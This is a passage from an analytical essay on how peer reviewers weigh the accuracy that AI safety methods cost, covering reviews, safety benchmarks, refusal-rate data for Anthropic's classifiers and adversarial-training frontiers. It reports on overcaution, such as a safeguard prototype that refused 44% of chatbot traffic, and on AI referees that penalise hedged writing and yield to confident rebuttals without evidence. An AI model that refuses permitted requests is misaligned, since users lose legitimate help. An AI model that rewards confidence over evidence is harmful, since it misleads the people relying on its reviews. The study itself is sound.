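No reviewer reported raising a score because the authors had eliminated a loss of accuracy. The once-for-all reviewer wrote that the authors had answered most concerns "to some extent" and called the idea "very novel", after earlier calling part of it limited in novelty. The reviewer didn't mention the uneven tradeoff again in that note, so it's unclear whether the authors had answered that point or the reviewer had decided that it mattered less. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of the once-for-all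 paper, the reviewers had some concerns about its significance but all agreed to accept it after a particularly good rebuttal. The meta-reviewer asked for one correction, to the equations.

The other reviews influenced both reviewers who lowered their scores. The few-shot reviewer initially called the paper's investigation thorough and impressive. This reviewer later read two colleagues' objections to the loss of clean accuracy, but cited novelty and the empirical investigation as the reasons for the lower score. The second reason might include the accuracy loss, though the reviewer doesn't say so. The backdoor reviewer became certain that the tradeoff was real and agreed with colleagues that the authors should have explored its cause.

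Authors can address most of these complaints, because adding an explanation to a paper usually takes less work than recovering fifteen points of accuracy. The area chair of the few-shot paper likewise asked for a discussion of the gap rather than its removal.

### What reviews of accepted papers can't show

All of these reviews are of papers that NeurIPS accepted. One accepted method lost fifteen points of clean accuracy, so a large loss doesn't always lead to rejection. But these reviews can't show how often it does. If reviewers had rejected half of all robustness papers because of lost accuracy, the published reviews would look much the same, because they would cover only the other half.

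The reviews also predate the papers that measure the alignment tax in language models, and reviewing has changed since then. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) sorts the individual criticisms in ICLR reviews by subject. Complaints about clarity fell from 24% of criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10% in reviews for the 2027 conference. Reviews of the same paper have also become more alike, as their average similarity rose from 0.53 in 2020 to 0.65 in 2026. Today's reviewers therefore may not give lost accuracy the same weight as reviewers did in 2020.

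ICLR's public reviews would be a better source for measuring a penalty for lost accuracy, because they cover papers that weren't accepted. *Twice-Told Critiques* counts 5,715 ICLR 2026 papers that were withdrawn or rejected on procedural grounds after review, 29% of those with three reviews. Authors may withdraw because of poor reviews, so a study of final decisions alone could miss many of the papers that reviewers judged most harshly. The study would also have to compare papers with similar safety gains, since a method that loses a lot of accuracy and adds little protection deserves to be rejected.

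*AppliedScientist* (2026), which tests an AI system for revising papers, counts the reasons for rejection in a random sample of 500 rejected ICLR papers. A language model sorted every criticism into problems of execution, such as missing comparisons and weak evidence, and problems with the idea, such as too little novelty or significance. Execution problems accounted for 48% of the rejections, problems with the idea for 35%, and both together for 17%.

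That count has no separate category for lost accuracy, which could belong to either group. A reviewer who asks for a comparison with other robust methods is criticising the execution, while one who thinks that no user would accept the loss is criticising the significance of the idea. The difference matters to authors because, on a separate set of papers, the revision system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the idea.

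Counting complaints about accuracy would not be enough to measure their effect, either. *PRAIB* (2026), a study of how AI systems review papers, analysed 804 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2025 for comparison. The average review listed 5.6 weaknesses and 3.7 strengths. Rejected papers received 5.93 weaknesses per review and accepted papers 5.24. Reviewers evidently find many faults in most accepted papers too, and the decision depends on which faults the reviewers and the area chair consider serious.

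### How common is the state-of-the-art objection?

A closely related complaint in natural language processing (NLP) is that a paper's results don't beat the best published ones. In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) list this among the poor rules of thumb that reviewers rely on. They argue that an engineering paper should improve on earlier methods, but that the improvement can be in something other than predictive performance, such as using less data or computation or making a model easier to interpret. They associate the focus on performance with problems including a lack of incentives for building robust systems.

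Rogers and Augenstein begin their explanation with the difficulty of the reviewer's task, which is to rank conference papers whose strengths and weaknesses have little in common. They describe an experiment at SIGCOMM 2006, a computer-networking conference, which assigned up to nine extra reviewers to papers that had divided opinion. The reviewers had to weigh faults such as an incomplete evaluation in one paper against narrow applicability in another, and were reportedly "nearly driven insane". Reviewers face the same kind of problem when they weigh a gain of thirty points in robust accuracy against a loss of fifteen points in clean accuracy.

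When a question is too hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing. Rogers and Augenstein suspect that reviewers replace "How good is this paper?" with "Are there any obvious ways to improve this paper?" If a method lowers accuracy, reviewers can always answer the second question by pointing to the drop, even when no known method could avoid it. Checking whether a paper beats the state of the art is even easier.

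This argument is based on experience and on research into how people make decisions, and it doesn't measure how often reviewers behave this way. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024), also an opinion paper, similarly argues that researchers across the field often seem to regard a result as good only if it beats the state of the art.

In *LAZYREVIEW*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled real reviews. They took their categories mainly from the reviewer guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main NLP conferences. According to those guidelines, state-of-the-art results are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a scientific contribution.

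The researchers used 684 reviews from 2022. They had GPT-4 pick out passages from the weaknesses sections that might match a discouraged type of criticism. This produced 1,776 passages, most of them a single sentence. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience then labelled 500 of these, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements. The most frequent type was a request for extra experiments without proper justification, followed by complaints about novelty and language errors.

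"Not SOTA", the label for criticism that a paper fails to beat the state of the art, wasn't among those three. Purkayastha and colleagues show the number of passages for each type in a bar chart without exact figures. Its scale ends at 80, so "Not SOTA" must account for fewer than 80 of the 500 passages, or less than 16%. "Not SOTA" was more common among the other 1,276 passages, which a language model labelled. On a sample of 100, the model's labels agreed only moderately with a human annotator's.

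The 16% is an upper limit, and it applies only to passages that already looked like lazy criticism, not to all criticism. A reviewer who gave good reasons for objecting to a loss of accuracy would not belong in the count. Even trained annotators found the types hard to tell apart. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 with the original guidelines and 0.52 after the researchers added categories and examples.

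The low ranking of "Not SOTA" fits the NeurIPS reviews, in which reviewers also raised novelty and missing experiments more often than lost accuracy. But the NLP reviews cover a whole field, in which few papers propose a safety method that lowers accuracy. The NeurIPS reviews are all about such methods but cover only a handful.

The program chairs of ACL 2023, the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, reported that rules of thumb of this kind accounted for 24.3% of the problems authors reported with their reviews. The figure covers all the types together, including reviewers' complaints about novelty, language errors and unfashionable topics, and the chairs gave no separate figure for the state-of-the-art objection. If the 14 types in the guidelines had been equally common, each would have accounted for less than 2%. The percentage is a share of the problems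 authors reported, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of reviews had this fault.

Purkayastha and colleagues also tested whether pointing out lazy criticism improves reviews. One pair of doctoral students rewrote 50 reviews using only the guidelines, and another pair rewrote the same reviews using the guidelines and labels marking the lazy sentences. Two other researchers judged the reviews rewritten with labels to be better justified than the originals in 85% of comparisons, and better justified than those rewritten with the guidelines alone in 70%. With only two students in each group, the difference between the groups could have come from one pair being more careful. Still, the result suggests that reviewers benefit from seeing which of their sentences are lazy.

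Rogers and Augenstein also doubted that criticising bad habits would be enough. They proposed that conferences announce their priorities in advance, ask reviewers only for separate scores, such as one for originality and one for technical soundness, and have the organisers combine them. But when the AI conference AAAI told its reviewers in 2013 how to work out an overall recommendation from their separate scores, the reviewers often ignored the instructions.

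### Is it risky to state the cost openly?

Authors who expect reviewers to punish a weakness have a reason to say less about it. *REAL ML* (2022) reports interviews with people who work in machine learning about how they disclose their papers' limitations. One participant disclosed only a few of the known limitations so as not to give reviewers "fuel" to "trash their paper". Another included three or four per paper on average, partly to avoid admitting too many. A third thought disclosure was important but worried that a long list would make the research seem less valuable.

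The interviews show that some authors hold back, but they don't establish that reviewers would have punished them. The few-shot paper is some evidence against this, since its area chair wanted the authors to say more about their loss of accuracy. But authors can't count on having such an area chair, and one of the paper's reviewers held the loss against it.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests that reviewers ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" For example, it argues that reviewers should prefer a paper with one simple idea that works and two negative results to a paper that combines three ideas to get the same improvement without testing them separately. The question also applies to lost accuracy. A reviewer who would have given a robust classifier a higher score if the paper had left out the column for clean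 accuracy is rewarding researchers for hiding the loss.

AI-written reviews could add to the pressure. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), Pangram Labs, which makes software that detects AI-written text, flagged 21% of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, so the true share may differ. Some conferences use AI reviews officially. In the first round, AAAI 2026 gave each submission one AI review and two human reviews.

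In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether two AI referees could be swayed by things unrelated to a paper's quality. In one experiment they varied how strongly the claims in ICLR 2025 submissions were worded and compared the resulting scores. They report that AI reviewing systems penalise cautious writing. The systems also gave way to confident rebuttals that offered no evidence.

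This could be bad for authors who are candid about a method's drawbacks. If they write that a defence "may be unsuitable where attacks are rare", an AI referee might score the paper lower for the hedging than if they had simply claimed that the defence makes classifiers secure. But the experiment varied the confidence of the writing, so it doesn't show that AI referees penalise the disclosure of a loss. Authors can report a loss without hedging, for example by writing "Clean accuracy falls from 95% to 87%".

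AI reviewers may also look for different weaknesses than people do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) grouped the weaknesses in human and AI reviews into 14 themes. Weak comparison with other methods was especially common in the AI reviews, while human reviews more often criticised the analysis of how much computation a method needs. An AI reviewer that asks for comparisons could help a safety paper by getting the best competing robust methods included, but could hurt it by demanding that a robust classifier match the clean accuracy of an undefended one.

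Researchers could easily test whether reporting a loss of accuracy prominently lowers a paper's review scores. They could give AI referees two versions of the same paper, with identical results and equally confident writing, one reporting the loss in the abstract and the other only in a table near the end. If the first version scored lower, authors would have good reason to fear that openness counts against them.

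## When is a reviewer right to object to lost accuracy?

A perfect safety score is easy to get if nothing else counts. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 photograph "cat" gives the same answer however an attacker alters the photograph, so attacks can't lower its accuracy. But its accuracy is only 10%, because a tenth of the photographs show cats. Similarly, a language model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer or a useful one.

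Real methods can end up partway to either of these. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks gave every image the same label. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built to stop its chatbot from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Few people ask a chatbot about such weapons, so nearly all of those refusals must have been mistakes.

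A large loss of accuracy is therefore a good reason to check where the safety comes from. The risk of mistaking a useless model for a safe one is greater with language models than with image classifiers. The classifier that always answers "cat" has a robust accuracy of only 10%, but a refusal always improves a language model's score on a test that counts harmful answers.

A reviewer is also right to object when another method gives the same protection and loses less accuracy. The better option may even be the original model. When Huang and colleagues trained LIMO on SafeChain, the model got worse at both science and safety.

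### Will developers use a method that has a cost?

Reviewers may also object that developers compete on capability, so they may leave out a safety method that makes their model look worse, and then it protects nobody. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to judging whether research reduces catastrophic risks, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) expect developers to weigh the benefits of each safety feature against its drawbacks, and warn that competition can lead teams to cut corners.

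Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful test of this argument because the company reported their drawbacks at several stages. The classifiers are separate models that read users' requests and the chatbot's replies, and stop an exchange that seems to involve forbidden information. They don't change the chatbot's weights, so the drawbacks to look for are extra refusals and extra computation.

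After the prototype, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and based the classifiers on a smaller model. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a version that covered only chemical weapons refused about 19 more conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the chatbot. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement over the prototype came from covering fewer kinds of weapon. With rules for the original four kinds, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

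Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They write that the earlier system's costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the approach. In the new design, a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers the chatbot has already computed, screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier for a second check. The table shows the costs of this production system, the previous generation and two designs the team tried in between.

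| System | Added computation (previous generation = 100) | Traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier reading request and reply together | 150 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 |

Attackers also found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the production system than in any of the others, so it does at least as well as the previous generation on every measure. The pair of classifiers in the third row refused less traffic than the production system but needed about eight times as much computation.

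The fall in refusals looks larger in the published summary of the change than in this table. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% in the new one. Those figures come from different versions and traffic, and the first counts conversations while the second counts queries. In the table, refusals fall by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The figures for computation are more consistent. If the previous generation added 23.7%, then 3.5% of that is 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives for the new system.

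This history gives some support to the adoption argument. Anthropic wrote that a system with the prototype's problems might be safer but might not be practical to deploy. A reviewer who said the same in 2025 would have been right about the prototype but wrong to conclude that the approach would never be practical, since a year later the added computation had fallen by a factor of almost 30. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for doing the research early because later developers are more likely to include a safety feature if earlier work has reduced its drawbacks.

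Developers sometimes adopt safeguards despite serious drawbacks. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that hand queries on some topics to a weaker model. The company said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, the company accepted tight restrictions at launch because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own tests.

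This company was selling a leading model in a crowded market, yet it accepted errors that annoyed its customers. A switch to a weaker model is less of a nuisance than a refusal, and one company's choice is weak evidence of what its competitors would do. Even so, whether developers adopt a safeguard evidently depends on how dangerous they think the model is, as well as on the safeguard's drawbacks. A reviewer who predicts that nobody will use a method should give a reason.

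### When the lost points matter less than they seem to

Some of the accuracy a safety method removes had little value. An ordinary classifier may get part of its score from features an attacker can reverse, and a language model may get part of its score from lucky guesses. A reviewer who insists on recovering those points may force the authors to bring back the weakness their method removed.

The benchmark may also have little to do with the intended use. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes can ignore a lower score in competition mathematics, but not a lower score in reading comprehension. Yuan's experiment is a similar case, because accuracy fell far more on one task than on the others.

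Authors should support these excuses with evidence, though. They can test a claim about guesses by telling the model to guess. If they say the benchmark is irrelevant, they should report results on a relevant one.

A safety method's drawbacks can shrink with later research, as the accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 has. How much a reviewer should count on this depends on the cause. Anthropic's team could reduce computation by redesigning the system, and could reduce refusals with better training data and thresholds. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, no redesign could avoid the loss of accuracy. Most papers fall between these cases, and a reviewer learns more from an explanation of the loss than from a promise that future work will remove it.

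### Safety relative to general capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that extra capability always helps, though the argument so far has treated gains in capability as good and losses as bad. A more capable model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it. When safety research increases general capability as a side effect, they call the increase a *capabilities externality*, and they regard its effect on overall safety as mixed.

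They propose that safety research should improve the balance between safety and capability, making models safer than they would have become by default. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate ImageNet classifiers already tend to be better at it. If a new method raises accuracy, and anomaly detection improves only as much as it normally does with that gain in accuracy, the method has produced a better classifier but has not improved the balance.

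Comparing a method's safety score with that of an ordinary model of equal capability can reverse a reviewer's ranking. Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary models always score ten points lower on safety than on capability, and that the starting model scores 60 on capability and 50 on safety. Method X raises these scores to 70 and 58, while Method Y changes them to 57 and 65. Many reviewers would prefer X because it improves both scores. But an ordinary model with a capability score of 70 would score 60 on safety, so X is two points less safe than expected. An ordinary model with a capability score of 57 would score 47 on safety, so Y is 18 points safer than expected.

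Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers measure both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes general measures such as ImageNet accuracy. They prefer methods that improve safety and leave capability roughly unchanged, and they don't treat a loss of capability as an achievement. They speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but a literal ratio would be enormous for a model that refuses everything, since it has perfect safety and almost no capability. Any comparison of this kind therefore also needs to require a minimum level of usefulness.

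Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer several objections. Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on now, and that safety researchers can use the advances everyone else is making. Some teams say they have the best motives and so must reach powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that a lasting lead is doubtful and that the resources might do more good in safety research. A third worry is that safety work creates false confidence and leads companies to release models sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this as a future danger, but note that many companies didn't even have a safety research team at the time.

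### How closely do safety benchmarks track capability?

The argument matters most if ordinary progress already raises scores on safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, such as MMLU and GSM8K. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of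 the other. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Safety property | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Correct labels for naturally difficult photographs | 97.9 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
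| MT-Bench | Answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7 |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1 |
| GCG | Resistance to automatically generated attack prompts | −28.4 |
| PGD on ImageNet | Resistance to small worst-case changes in pixels | −41.8 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

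For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and several safety benchmarks in the table are above that. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the benchmarks they studied largely measure general capability.

Researchers have used both ImageNet-A and PGD attacks to study robustness. A larger or better-trained classifier will usually do better on ImageNet-A, so a paper about it can report gains in both accuracy and robustness. But among the 63 adversarially trained classifiers that Ren and colleagues compared, the more accurate ones tended to be less robust to PGD attacks. A reviewer who prefers papers that raise both scores will therefore tend to prefer one that tests on ImageNet-A, even if its only contribution is a better classifier. If enough reviewers do this, researchers who want to publish on safety will choose problems that ordinary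 progress was already solving.

The choice of metric can have the same effect within one safety property. The *Brier score* measures the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. It's the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}},$$

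where $c$ is the stated confidence and $a_c$ is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. Suppose that one model is right 60% of the time and always says that it is 60% sure. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is $0+0.6\times0.4=0.24$. Another model is right 90% of the time but always claims to be certain. Its score is $0.01+0.9\times0.1=0.10$. The overconfident model gets the better score because it knows more. Across the chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and only 20.1% for calibration error.

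Reviewers usually have to judge what a particular method does to one model, and a correlation between models doesn't show that. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on the same model, but they doubt that researchers will keep to same-model comparisons. They cite research on image corruption, where early papers used metrics that controlled for capability but later ones drifted away from them. Reviewers can at least enforce same-model comparisons in the papers they receive.

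A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant. Ren and colleagues argue that larger models will probably improve it anyway, so safety researchers could do more good elsewhere. But someone who has to deploy a model this year can't wait for the next one. A low correlation doesn't guarantee a good benchmark either. The figures describe chat models from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again as training methods change.

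The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* favours methods that raise both scores, because developers are most likely to adopt them. The adoption point is fair, and such a method deserves credit if it makes a model safer than an ordinary model of the same capability. But a paper can also succeed without raising capability. ICLR published *Constitutional Classifiers++* in 2026, although the system only adds checks around a chatbot and can't make it more capable.

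### Name a rival or name a use

A reviewer is right to object to lost accuracy when they can name either a rival method that achieves the same safety with less loss of accuracy, or a use of the model for which the loss is unacceptable.

The rival must provide the same protection against the same attack, with similar data and computation, and must have been available when the authors did their work. Mądry's network is a rival to the classifier that always answers "cat" and easily beats it on clean and robust accuracy. An undefended classifier isn't a rival to either, because it offers almost no protection, so the NeurIPS reviewers who compared the few-shot method with ordinary training had not yet justified their objection.

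Reviewers can't catch every bad method by comparing it with rivals. No language model gives fewer harmful answers than one that refuses everything, so a reviewer may be unable to name an equally safe rival. She can still object that the model fails for every use. Anthropic's prototype is open to the same objection as a general chatbot, because it refuses 44% of its traffic, which is too much for such a product.

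Naming a use also draws attention to people whose experience may differ from the average. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, when tested alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often. A refusal rate of 0.05% over all traffic could therefore hide a much higher rate for chemistry teachers, and a reviewer could reasonably ask for their rate.

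Authors can prepare for this objection by deciding how much loss they will accept before they tune the method. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. One limit let the false alarm rate rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

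A loss of accuracy that is unacceptable in one use doesn't always justify rejecting the paper. The few-shot classifier makes up for its lost accuracy only if attacks are common, so it is unsuitable for a family photo album but may be suitable for a spam filter that spammers constantly test. If the paper recommends the method for both, the reviewer can ask the authors to withdraw the claim about photo albums and keep the one about spam filters.

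A reviewer who suspects that a better method exists should name it even if she has no figures for it, because the authors may be able to run the comparison during the rebuttal. If she writes only that accuracy fell by eight points, they have nothing to test.

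## What does a trade-off frontier show that a single score hides?

A reviewer who argues that a rival method is better needs to know how accurate it is at the same level of safety as the proposed method. Papers often report one operating point for each method, and two methods rarely have the same level of safety at those points. A trade-off frontier shows a method's accuracy at several levels of safety, so the reviewer has more points to compare.

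### How researchers draw a frontier

Researchers try several values of a setting that trades safety against accuracy, such as the robustness weight in TRADES or the proportion in which Lin and colleagues mixed a model's weights from before and after RLHF. They measure safety and accuracy at each value and plot the results. They then remove every point that another point beats on one measure and at least matches on the other, and the remaining points form the frontier.

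The same procedure works for points from different methods. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) compares eleven kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, all with the same network design. The table lists the six with the highest clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with the usual perturbation limit of 8.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | On the frontier? |
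|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 85.50 | 37.20 | Yes |
| KD+SWA | 84.06 | 49.82 | Yes |
| WA | 83.50 | 49.89 | Yes |
| EWAT | 82.80 | 48.20 | No, WA dominates it |
| RPAT++ | 82.63 | 51.00 | Yes |
| ReBAT | 82.09 | 50.72 | No, RPAT++ dominates it |

A method is on the frontier if its robust accuracy is higher than that of every method above it in the list. Four methods meet this condition. RPAT++, Wang and Liu's own method, also dominates the five methods not in the table. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because many of the rivals' scores come from earlier papers.

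### One network for the whole curve

Drawing a curve for a single method normally means training a new network at every setting, and adversarial training is slow. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, which NeurIPS published in 2020, avoids most of that work with a network that takes the setting as an input. It starts from a common objective,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{attack}}\big],$$

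where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on unaltered images, $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on altered ones, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives Mądry's method.

The training program draws $\lambda$ separately for each image from the list 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. It uses this value to weight the two losses and feeds it to the network. Small added networks turn $\lambda$ into a multiplier $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each group of internal values $h$, which becomes $\gamma h+\beta$, so the network can process the same image differently depending on $\lambda$. After training, a user can change the balance between clean and robust accuracy by entering another $\lambda$.

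The first version didn't work. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, robust accuracy stayed between 61.8% and 62.6% as $\lambda$ fell from 1 to 0.1, and clean accuracy never reached 94%. The researchers traced the problem to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using their running mean and variance. These statistics were similar for all positive values of $\lambda$ but very different at zero. Giving the network two normalisation steps, one for $\lambda=0$ and one for everything else, solved most of the problem.

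With that change, one SVHN network could move from 94.4% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy to 97.1% and 37.3%. The first setting would make fewer mistakes overall than the second if attackers altered more than about 10% of the images. The network's curve ran close to the one the researchers got by training a separate network for each $\lambda$, and in places above it. The network also worked at values of $\lambda$ not used in training, such as 0.15 and 0.7.

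A further version lets the user choose how much of the network to run, which adds computation as a third measure. On CIFAR-10 at three-quarters of the full width, its most robust setting beat the most robust network trained at a fixed $\lambda$ by 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of robust accuracy. The parts that take $\lambda$ as input add only about 1.7% to the computation. The method does not remove the tradeoff, as one of the paper's reviewers complained, but it makes measuring the whole curve practical.

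### A gain of 0.19 points

ReBAT, one of the methods in the first table, treats adversarial training as a contest between trainer and attacker and tries to keep the two in balance. As an optional change, its developers suggest raising the attacker's limit partway through training, for example from 8 to 10. RPAT++ adds a term to ReBAT's objective. For an image halfway between the original and the altered version, the term pushes the network's output towards the midpoint of its outputs for those two versions. Wang and Liu tested both methods with and without the stronger training attack.

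| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 82.09 | 50.72 | 66.41 | 62.70 |
| ReBAT, stronger attack | 77.57 | 50.91 | 64.24 | 61.47 |
| RPAT++ | 82.63 | 51.00 | 66.82 | 63.07 |
| RPAT++, stronger attack | 79.25 | 51.25 | 65.25 | 62.25 |

The stronger attack raises ReBAT's robust accuracy by 0.19 points and lowers its clean accuracy by 4.52. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, that is about 19 more correct answers under attack and 452 more mistakes without one. The change reduces the total number of mistakes only if attackers alter more than 96% of the images. A paper that reported only robust accuracy could still present the change as an improvement.

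Both averages reverse the order of the two ReBAT versions. RPAT++ without the stronger attack has higher clean and robust accuracy than either version of ReBAT, so no average is needed to compare them.

RPAT++ with the stronger attack remains on the frontier because its robust accuracy of 51.25% is the highest in the table. Wang and Liu advise against using it by default because both averages fall, but a user who expects nearly every image to be an attack might reasonably choose it.

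These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, the saved version of the network that did best against a 20-step attack. For the networks saved at the end of training, ReBAT with the stronger attack has 51.09% robust accuracy and plain RPAT++ has 50.71%, so RPAT++ no longer dominates it, though differences this small may be due to chance.

With the stronger attack, the final RPAT++ and ReBAT networks also tie at 51.09% robust accuracy, but RPAT++ has higher clean accuracy (79.47% against 78.82%). By the usual definition, RPAT++ dominates. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which one model dominates another only if it is better on every measure, so both methods would stay on the frontier. Shan and colleagues argue that someone who cares only about the tied measure has no performance reason to discard either model, and might choose by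 price or availability.

### What an average assumes

The harmonic mean of clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$ is

$$H=\frac{2cr}{c+r}.$$

The harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy is low whenever either score is low. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy has an arithmetic mean of 47.5% and a harmonic mean of zero, so the harmonic mean is useful for ruling out methods that do well on only one of the two.

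The harmonic mean $H$ of clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$ also weights the two, but the weighting is harder to see than in the ordinary mean. A small gain in clean accuracy raises $H$ by $2r^2/(c+r)^2$ per point, and a small gain in robust accuracy raises it by $2c^2/(c+r)^2$. One point of robust accuracy therefore counts as much as $(c/r)^2$ points of clean accuracy. At ReBAT's scores, that is $(82.09/50.72)^2$, or about 2.6. This weighting is right for someone who cares about the total number of mistakes if attackers alter about 72% of the images, compared with 50% for the ordinary mean.

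In Wang and Liu's comparison of eleven methods, which method ranks first depends on the type of average used. KD+SWA has the highest mean, at 66.94, while RPAT++ has the highest harmonic mean. Both are on the frontier. KD+SWA's clean accuracy is 1.43 points higher than RPAT++'s, and its robust accuracy is 1.18 points lower, so it makes fewer mistakes as long as attackers alter less than about 55% of the images.

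### Measuring a frontier by its area

Some researchers summarise a whole frontier with one number, its *hypervolume*. *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) defines it for measures where higher is better. Each point on the frontier is the upper corner of a box, and all the boxes share a lower corner, a chosen reference point that is worse than every point on the frontier. The hypervolume is the total space the boxes cover, counting any overlap once.

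With two measures, the boxes are rectangles and the hypervolume is an area. A single point $(c,r)$ with reference $(c_0,r_0)$ covers an area of $(c-c_0)(r-r_0)$. If the reference is zero on both measures, ReBAT covers $82.09\times50.72=4{,}163.6$. The version with the stronger attack adds a strip 77.57 wide and 0.19 high, for a total of 4,178.3. RPAT++ alone covers 4,214.1.

The next table repeats the calculation with other reference points, giving clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second. It leaves out RPAT++ with the stronger attack.

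| Reference point | ReBAT | ReBAT, stronger attack | Both versions of ReBAT | RPAT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4,163.6 | 3,949.1 | 4,178.3 | 4,214.1 |
| (0, 50) | 59.1 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 82.6 |
| (80, 50) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

RPAT++ dominates both versions of ReBAT, so it has the largest area in every row. But its lead over their combined area is 0.9% in the first row, 12% in the second and 75% in the third, and a paper could report any of these as its improvement in hypervolume. The plain version of ReBAT covers more area than the version with the stronger attack when measured from (0, 0), but less when measured from (0, 50).

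Researchers often set the reference point by a rule. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) takes the lowest value on the frontier for each measure and subtracts a tenth of the frontier's range on that measure. Among the four versions of ReBAT and RPAT++, only the two RPAT++ versions are on the frontier, with robust accuracies of 51.00 and 51.25, so the rule sets the reference for robust accuracy at 50.975. Both versions of ReBAT fall below that and would have a hypervolume of zero, even though plain ReBAT trails plain RPAT++ by only about half a point of clean accuracy and 0.28 points of robust accuracy.

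When neither set of points dominates the other, the choice of reference point can determine which set covers more area. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which one set covers 44 units and the other covers 40, but after the reference point moves, the first covers 48 and the second covers 49.

### Different users need different points

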